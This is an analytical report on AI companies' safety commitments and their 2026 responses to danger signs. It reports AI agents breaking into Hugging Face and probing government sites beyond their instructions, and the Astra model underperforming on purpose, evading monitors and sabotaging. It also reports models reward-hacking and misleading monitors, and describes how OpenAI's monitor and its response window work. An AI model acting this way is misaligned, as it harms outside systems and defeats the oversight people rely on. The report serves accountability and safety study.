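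Even on a generous reading, the pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100,000 chips, reserves 20,000 for safety for four years, and triples its total every year. Safety gets 20% of the chips in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. If OpenAI had instead promised a fixed share of its computing power each quarter, the share would not have shrunk, and the team could have checked it every three months.

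### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and made senior staff in other teams responsible for areas such as biology and hacking.

OpenAI denied this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. These leaders cover the three dangers for which OpenAI's framework has thresholds. Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)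 was updated on 18 August.

Both accounts are consistent with Scandinaro leaving the post. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic in February, so he led the team for only about five months before moving to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether the remaining staff still form a team. The Next Web concluded that no single team now has a complete overview, but Jain should have one if all three research leaders really report to her. Who sets the staff's day-to-day priorities matters more, because someone who tests a model for biological risks will find it harder to delay a launch if their immediate boss is responsible for that launch. Lists of the team's members and managers before and after July would settle most of these questions.

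The Next Web also wrote that the old team was responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a critical threshold. But OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, so losing the team would not remove that procedure. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible Critical rating, which shows the company could still act on a bad test result. But much of the testing may have taken place under the old arrangement, so later models will give better evidence of how well the new one works.

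### Anthropic's transfer of researchers

In November 2026 Anthropic moved staff in the other direction, transferring "a significant number of researchers" from capability work to alignment and safety, according to a summary of an essay by Amodei that a reader posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader also said that Anthropic was working on protecting its model weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), also on LessWrong, quoted Amodei as saying in the essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

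"A significant number" could mean 2% of the capability staff or 20%. Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase whether the researchers will stay in their new jobs once training resumes. Another reader wondered whether the delay was partly for show, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. The reassigned staff might also have been between projects. A third reader replied that if the company were faking the delay, an employee would probably expose it. That is plausible for an outright lie, but employees are much less likely to speak out if managers gradually move people back in the spring.

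Anthropic's roadmap offers a better check because some of its goals have dates. If the extra staff help the company meet its July 2027 security goal early, outsiders will have some evidence that the transfer was useful. The roadmap currently has no dated goal for alignment, so it would be much harder to judge what the researchers achieved there.

Staff counts also become less informative as AI does more of the research. If 50 researchers moved to safety but the AI agents they had supervised kept working on capabilities under someone else, the division of staff would change a lot, but the division of total research effort might hardly change. For a company that has automated much of its research, the division of computing power is probably a better guide to that effort than the division of staff.

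### The promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing, security, research on the risks of AI and public reporting. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies were keeping them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a score of zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise.

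The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four items out of 30. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum's published guidance on putting such commitments into practice may have helped its members, but they are also the companies with the most reason to have such practices already.

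The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in the body of the paper, but the company scores they report fit only the lower figure. The next weakest of the areas they highlight was paying outsiders to report flaws, which averaged 34%. The table shows the items that the fewest companies met.

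| Promise | Companies with adequate public evidence |
|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Google, Inflection |
| Share information with government | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Test for all the listed risks | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Help citizens understand AI | None |

The first item, the most relevant to staffing, required a company to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection had included such assessments in their launch preparations and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not meet this item, so a company can do well on the list without showing that its safety team has adequate resources or authority.

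Some of the scoring was generous. Companies that made no audio or image models could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Labelling accounted for four items, as many as Apple met in total. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety charity, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Security scores may be too low, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. At least one company met each of the three security items, though, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

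A good score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. A good score would be better evidence of influence where the commitment required something expensive and unprofitable, but companies often scored low in those areas.

### Documents on time, tests in a hurry

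At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft and Meta published theirs that month. It probably helped that the deadline was fixed and that anyone could check whether a framework had been published. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be as specific about what would count as keeping them. But a company can publish a framework on time without assigning staff to carry it out, and Anthropic later withdrew the most demanding promise in its framework.

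The record on testing and safety reports in early 2025 was worse. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that Google DeepMind had gone weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and that the first version of the report, published in April, had little detail. Public reporting was the only White House commitment that required companies to publish what they had done, so outsiders could notice this lapse without a leak. The lapse came after Wang and colleagues' cut-off date and did not affect Google's score.

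Obsolete also relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Faster testing isn't always worse, since a computer can run many tests in parallel. But laboratory trials and long tests by outside experts, both of which OpenAI's framework allows for, would probably be hard to fit into a few days. A company with so little time is likely to rely on quick tests, which had already left Anthropic unable to tell how dangerous its models were.

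Outside testing can also stop too early. A reader of the same article pointed out that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and that Anthropic did not hire Apollo to test the final version. Anthropic may well have fixed the problem, but Apollo's evidence was about the early version, which the public never used.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced an expert panel's review of eight companies and reported that the gap between promises and practice was still large in December 2025. The panel mainly blamed the uneven depth and quality of the measures the companies had put in place. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the review, campaigns for stricter regulation.

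### How much of a company works on safety?

These promises would be easier to judge if each company regularly published the share of its staff, spending and computing power that goes to safety. The available figures for OpenAI are much rougher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later led *AI 2027*, estimated in Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were still at the company. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his estimate depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. Neither this headcount nor Kahn's reporting gives a share that OpenAI has confirmed.

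Safety's share of spending matters because safety researchers compete with everyone else in the company for chips and engineers. A fast-growing AI company can double its safety budget while giving safety a lower priority. If spending on safety rises from $100 million to $200 million while total spending rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, safety's share falls from 10% to 5%.

But a company can make the share it spends on safety look large by counting commercial work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting model weights from theft also protects the company's most valuable property. For example, a company that spent 2% of its research budget on controlling future systems, 8% on making its current chatbot behave and 5% on security could truthfully report that 15% went to safety, although only 2% went to the problem OpenAI's Superalignment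 team worked on. OpenAI made this distinction itself in 2023, when it described the team's work as additional to its efforts to make ChatGPT safer.

A share of computing power also depends on the total it is measured against. If half of a company's chips serve customers and the other half do research, 10% of all its computing power equals 20% of its research computing power, and the company can choose whichever figure sounds better. A low share is not always a bad sign, since testing a model for dangerous abilities usually takes far less computing power than training it.

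Anthropic has proposed tracking how companies divide their computing power. The figures would be most useful if companies separately reported work on future systems, work on current products, and security, used the same definitions each year, and let an outside auditor check the figures. Even good figures would answer only part of the question, because a safety team with plenty of computing power could still have little influence over launch dates.

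### The case for breaking up safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times. It dissolved its Superalignment team and later a group working on readiness for AGI. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. The head of ethics left soon after, having spent less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

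These changes have a reasonable defence. After OpenAI folded the Superalignment researchers into its research division in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping them in a separate team might have been a mistake, partly because separation can set safety staff against the rest of the company. A separate team may also learn about a model too late to change how the company trains it, and may produce warnings that nobody acts on. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can spot problems earlier and help fix them.

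Safety researchers who work in product teams may lose the independence to say that a model isn't ready. The Information noted that the 2024 reorganisation appeared to concentrate more power under Altman, who also sat on the new board committee for safety. Researchers in product teams can also easily end up doing product work instead of research on future risks, because only the product has a launch date.

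By Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left the company by August 2024, some of them before the reorganisation. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic that month, and Obsolete reported that Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November. These departures weakened OpenAI more than AI safety as a whole, since researchers who change companies can continue the same work. But they are evidence against the idea that OpenAI was getting more safety work done by distributing it across the company.

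To judge the 2026 changes, The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. That would be informative, but it might take a long time and would miss a dangerous model that nobody recognised as dangerous. OpenAI could provide better evidence sooner by reporting, a year after the reorganisation, how many of the transferred staff still spend most of their time on safety, how much computing power they asked for and received, and how often their objections delayed or changed a release.

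## What did the companies do when the danger signs came?

The companies added safeguards or slowed down, usually for days or weeks. OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 after its own models had acted without permission. It also released Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking, less than a month after it first suspected the model was that dangerous. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, but in November it decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than the company's published rules do, and Anthropic's delay seems to have been its leaders' own decision.

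### Two precautions at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy at the time required level 3 safeguards in that situation, so the company released the model with new filters and tighter security. The policy led the company to act on a suspicion, as a good rule should, even though staff had not established that the model was that dangerous.

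Anthropic gave up fairly little by following the rule, though. Few customers want help with dangerous pathogens, and the company did not have to cancel the launch. That month, it also decided to leave sophisticated insiders out of the security standard, which made the rule a little easier to meet just as it took effect.

The next precaution was against hacking. In spring 2026, Anthropic let only selected users try a preview of its Mythos model, and in June it released a safer version. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with the June launch. Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company could have sold Mythos to anyone without breaking its own rules.

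Anthropic presumably gave up a few months of sales of Mythos, its strongest model. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and Mythos is a fair example. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. Anthropic also had a self-interested reason to be cautious, because a serious attack by someone using Mythos would have badly damaged its reputation.

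### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had less choice. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what could resume.

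The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company shifted resources towards safety as well.

OpenAI has explained the pause in two slightly different ways. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. On 1 September it attributed the two-week pause to the incident alone, which fits the dates better. According to Axios, OpenAI staff said at a security conference in the first week of August that the company was already slowing down its testing to improve security. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical only on the night of 6 August, so the slowdown had probably begun before then.

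OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has given a figure only for the computing power used by its new monitoring system. In that system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

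Suppose OpenAI has 120 units of computing power for this work and uses 20 of them for monitoring. That leaves 100 to run models, so the company gets about a sixth less work from the same chips. Over a year, that is like losing two months of the monitored work, a bigger loss for that work than the two-week pause.

The system still leaves a model time to do damage. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection.

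### Astra's four weeks

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. It then extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing down one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

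On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller jobs involving Astra. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work as it moved jobs into more secure environments. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, but kept some small experimental runs on hold.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, the company judged its safeguards good enough for release.

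By the time OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, it had already decided that it met the conditions for continuing, so the framework's rule about halting at Critical stopped only what the company had already chosen to stop. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion instead of waiting for certainty. But the order of events also shows how a less careful company could avoid the halt, by continuing to develop the model and delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready.

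OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that businesses would get it first. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within a week, according to Android Authority. OpenAI planned to give more people working on defence access later to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which were first available to a few testers.

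By OpenAI's own tests, the month's work improved the safeguards considerably. In one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one success. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also has filters and can restrict suspicious accounts.

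OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, using tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Astra never tried. This is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Astra may also have learned to handle this particular situation, since OpenAI knew by then what to look for.

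OpenAI spent August expanding its monitoring, then released Astra, a model that was better at evading it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed.

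The company responds that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra could have been flagged less often because it behaved better or because it hid its misbehaviour better. Better behaviour is the more likely explanation, since most of Astra's successful evasions came when testers asked for them. But the number of flags can't settle the question, because Astra can sometimes evade the monitors.

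### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on 25 September, four weeks after restarting the large run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

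In October OpenAI gave a more immediate reason for the pause. A research model had gained limited internet access that September through a configuration error, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had contained the incident. Both explanations could be true, but if the configuration error was the reason, OpenAI paused within weeks at most, whereas if the government websites were, it was responding to behaviour from months earlier.

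Three days after the pause began, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Jain, the head of safety, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful to customers, but also more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

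The pause lasted about six days. OpenAI cut off internet access for its most advanced models in training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The exercise also revealed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version.

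OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the decision to restart was entirely its own. Outsiders had reason to want an independent check, because a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

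### Anthropic's threshold and its delay

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The immediate consequence for the company was mostly extra scrutiny of its risk reports, and the announcement did not trigger an automatic pause.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company decided it should meet a new, higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. He does not cite the threshold there, and he says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

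*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company had also paused some launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any newly trained, frontier-advancing model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

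The delay is probably the clearest case of a company slowing down without a rule or an accident forcing it to. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, partly because of how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Two months later his own company slowed down, though it had just sold shares to the public and had new investors to satisfy.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the six-week delay may have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it seems. OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and the reader thought Chinese companies were also falling behind. If so, the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in a close race against a rival that had not slowed down.

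### What the preparations missed

OpenAI had prepared for dangerous hacking ability, but mostly for other people misusing it. In an earlier plan, *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI set up a council to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse. It also worked with other developers to understand how attackers might weaponize AI. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking OpenAI's own test, and no outside attacker was involved.

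OpenAI monitored its staff's use of frontier models and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest because those models had both advanced abilities and access to tools or sensitive systems. But it did not monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools. It had underestimated the risk of its hacking tests, which give a capable model the tools for an attack and push it strongly to use them.

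OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its publicly available models at the time would probably have prevented the incident. It had a sensible reason for leaving them off during the test, even though the model was most likely to do harm there. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to remove its refusals and encourage it to be as harmful as it can. This makes a capability test more dangerous than ordinary use, so the containment around it has to make up for the missing safeguards. In July, the containment wasn't strong enough.

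OpenAI's safeguards were still not strong enough in September, when the configuration error occurred. By 18 August the company had begun to introduce network controls so that no single compromised job or service would let a model reach the internet. These controls may not have covered the affected system yet, but OpenAI had restarted its largest run, believing its research environment was ready. Its first pause was probably too short or covered too little.

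Detection was slow as well. OpenAI was still reviewing the summer's incidents on government websites in late September. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, after a broad search that it began only because of the conspicuous break-in at Hugging Face.

The frameworks also leave a gap because their thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so whichever models broke in had not been given the rating that calls for a halt. OpenAI rightly stopped its research runs anyway, but it had to improvise. A company could add a simpler rule that any serious unauthorised action by a model stops all similar runs until someone outside the project has established the cause.

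### The staff who doubt the next models can be made safe

Some people inside the companies think better containment will not be enough. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. She reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and her sources said these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

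According to the sources, reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, and a more capable model gets better at earning them by cheating, including by getting around its safeguards. They also said that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and that some have given the monitors a misleading account of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

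Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to restrict future frontier models to internal use or stop training new ones. Several said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People with direct knowledge of the models feared leaders would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so has drawbacks. It cited its pretraining delay as an example, six days before Amodei's essay described the delay in full.

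Anthropic is right about internal models. The break-in at Hugging Face came from unreleased models, so a policy of never releasing them would not have prevented it. Keeping models internal would also give outsiders less chance to notice problems. It prevents customers from misusing a model, but does little about a model that its own developer can't control. Neither company's reply addresses the more basic claim that researchers do not yet know how to control the most advanced models.

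The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common a view is at companies with thousands of employees. Worried employees are probably also more willing to talk to a reporter. But the technical part of their account matches OpenAI's own findings about Astra, so it is hard to dismiss them as a few pessimists, even if most of their colleagues are more hopeful.

### Rules, incidents, pressure or judgement?

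Companies paused or delayed training three times in the year that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The table groups the main decisions by their apparent cause.

| Decision | Trigger | Known cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Possible help with making weapons | Filters and security, at a cost Anthropic called reasonable | Published rule |
| Restricted release of Mythos, spring 2026 | Hacking ability | Postponed sales | Free choice |
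| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Research delays, with no figure given | Incident |
| OpenAI's controls on Astra, from 7 August 2026 | Possible Critical rating | Delays, plus monitoring at about 20% of the computing monitored | Rule, made more urgent by the incident |
| OpenAI's second training pause, 25 September 2026 | Unauthorised actions and internet access | About six days of training | Incident |
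| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | A more persistent model | A later launch | Choice, after researchers objected |
| Anthropic's statement on its research threshold, 10 November 2026 | Faster AI progress | Closer scrutiny of its reports | Published rule, without an automatic pause |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 | Need for better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Free choice |

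Published rules had a clear effect when they required safeguards, but they have done much less to stop development. OpenAI's framework is the partial exception. Axios reported that it required the company to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. Without the testing the framework calls for, OpenAI might also have discovered Astra's hacking ability much later, perhaps from its customers.

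Incidents explain OpenAI's training pauses much better. Both pauses followed unauthorised behaviour, and in July the company stopped its riskiest research runs at once. This way of deciding when to pause is worrying because something has to go wrong first. It worked in 2026 because the incidents were small enough to recover from.

Public pressure probably affected the announcements more than the decisions. OpenAI disclosed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, though the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported it. The company announced its September pause almost at once, but waited more than three weeks, until 23 October, to report that training had resumed. In the meantime, anyone following the news would have thought OpenAI was being more cautious than it was. But it stopped research runs in July well before it published an account of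 doing so, which is hard to explain as public relations.

Politics could also have influenced Anthropic. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end close to the start of a new Congress, and Lotz reported growing calls for restrictions on AI. A company that expects new laws has reason to look responsible beforehand. That could explain why Amodei publicised the delay in an essay about legislation. It explains the delay itself less well, because waiting would have been expensive for Anthropic if it had really been ready to train.

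Leaders' judgement is the best remaining explanation for Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos and for the company's delay. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on judgement, but the researchers who objected seem to have mattered at least as much as the executives. But judgement can change. According to Axios, Anthropic called in June for a global pause in AI development. By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while delaying his company's next model. Both positions can be sincere, but outsiders could not have predicted the second from the first.

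These cases don't settle whether promises to pause make a difference, because models became much more dangerous during 2026. Companies had more reason to stop in November than in February, whatever their policies said. A fair comparison would need the same model under both policies. Anthropic's old promise, which had no exception for competition, might have produced a longer delay, or the company might have rewritten it at that point instead.

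The public also sees mainly the cases in which a company acted on a danger sign. If executives at any of these companies read a bad test result and carried on, their decision probably left no public record. The fears of the employees who spoke to Mills suggest that such cases may exist, but we don't know how many there are.

Anthropic's next decision, whether to start pretraining in January 2027 as planned, will be a useful test. Its roadmap gives it until July to broadly improve the security of its internal systems. If the January work is unfinished and OpenAI is training at full speed, a further delay would hurt Anthropic much more than the first. Amodei has said the company would delay again if needed, but he did not say what result would make that necessary.

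## How prepared do independent reviewers find the companies?

Most of the evidence on how the companies handled the dangers of 2026 comes from the companies themselves. Some outsiders grade them on public evidence and find the leaders ahead of their rivals but badly prepared for AI that matches or exceeds people. METR has also examined private evidence and has repeatedly agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. By October 2026, though, METR's main reason for this judgment was that the models were not capable enough to cause one.

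### Nine companies and a C+

Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face, the release of Astra, or Anthropic's training delay.

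The table compares the overall grades with those in the two 2025 editions. On the institute's scale an A is worth 4.0, and anything below 0.7 is an F. Z.ai is a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
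| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved during 2025, but none of the three leading companies has improved since. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means very little, because a drop of only 0.03 took its score across the boundary at 2.3. The institute still gives the grade as C+ in its text.

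A company may have improved even if its score stayed flat, because reviewers may expect more of a company whose models have become more dangerous, and because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026. Some of the changes in scores are probably noise. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved, but its practices are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, and it still had no published safety framework at the end.

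The grades for existential safety are the most relevant to transformative AI. They cover a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest mainly because of their research and their help to others.

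The reviewers' judgment seems harsh on Google DeepMind, since Shah and colleagues describe a strategy at length. But they call it a research agenda and leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work. The reviewers are right if they meant that no company has a strategy for superintelligence.

One reviewer also objected to relying on methods that look for misalignment inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which relies heavily on detection, but it goes too far, because a company that detects a fault early and can repair its cause does prevent harm. Detection fails when the company misses the fault or doesn't know how to fix it.

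### How Anthropic got its grade

The institute prepares a grading sheet for each area that explains the indicators and lists the evidence about every company, preferring the company's own documents to news reports. A reviewer reads the sheet, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives each company one letter grade for the whole area. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get each company's overall score.

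The sheet for risk assessment, for example, has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- how thoroughly the company tried to draw out the model's full ability
- controlled trials of how much the model helps people to cause harm
- independent review of the company's tests
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report flaws

One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. But reviewers also found that Anthropic had no independent audit, and that no company had run controlled trials with human participants on the flagship models under review. Anthropic received a C+ in this area.

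It also received a B− for both current harms and its safety framework, a D+ for existential safety, a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing. Converted back into numbers, the six letter grades average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, apparently because the institute rounds each area's average down to the nearest letter.

Under this method, a company can make up for having no plan to control a superintelligence by being open about how it instructs its models. On risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety alone, Anthropic's grades average only 2.1, a C. OpenAI's average about 2.0 and Google DeepMind's about 1.8. The three companies still rank in the same order, but their overall grades overstate how well they are preparing for transformative AI.

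### What the grades measure

The grades measure a company's practices and how much it discloses about them, not how much harm those practices prevent. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely publish that information.

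Disclosure seems to affect the rankings a lot. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places. xAI answered it for the December edition but not in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh. But the reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of minors.

Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework within months of weakening it by withdrawing its promise to pause. One reviewer thought the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still came first because four of the nine companies had no framework and the other four had less detailed ones.

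The institute is not neutral. Its ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company filled in the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would determine only a thirtieth of the overall grade. They do not affect the grades for existential safety.

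The choice of reviewers probably matters more. The reviewers include the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, a researcher who initiated a well-known statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. A panel less worried about extinction might have given Anthropic and OpenAI a C for existential safety, but it would have been less likely to rank Mistral or DeepSeek above them.

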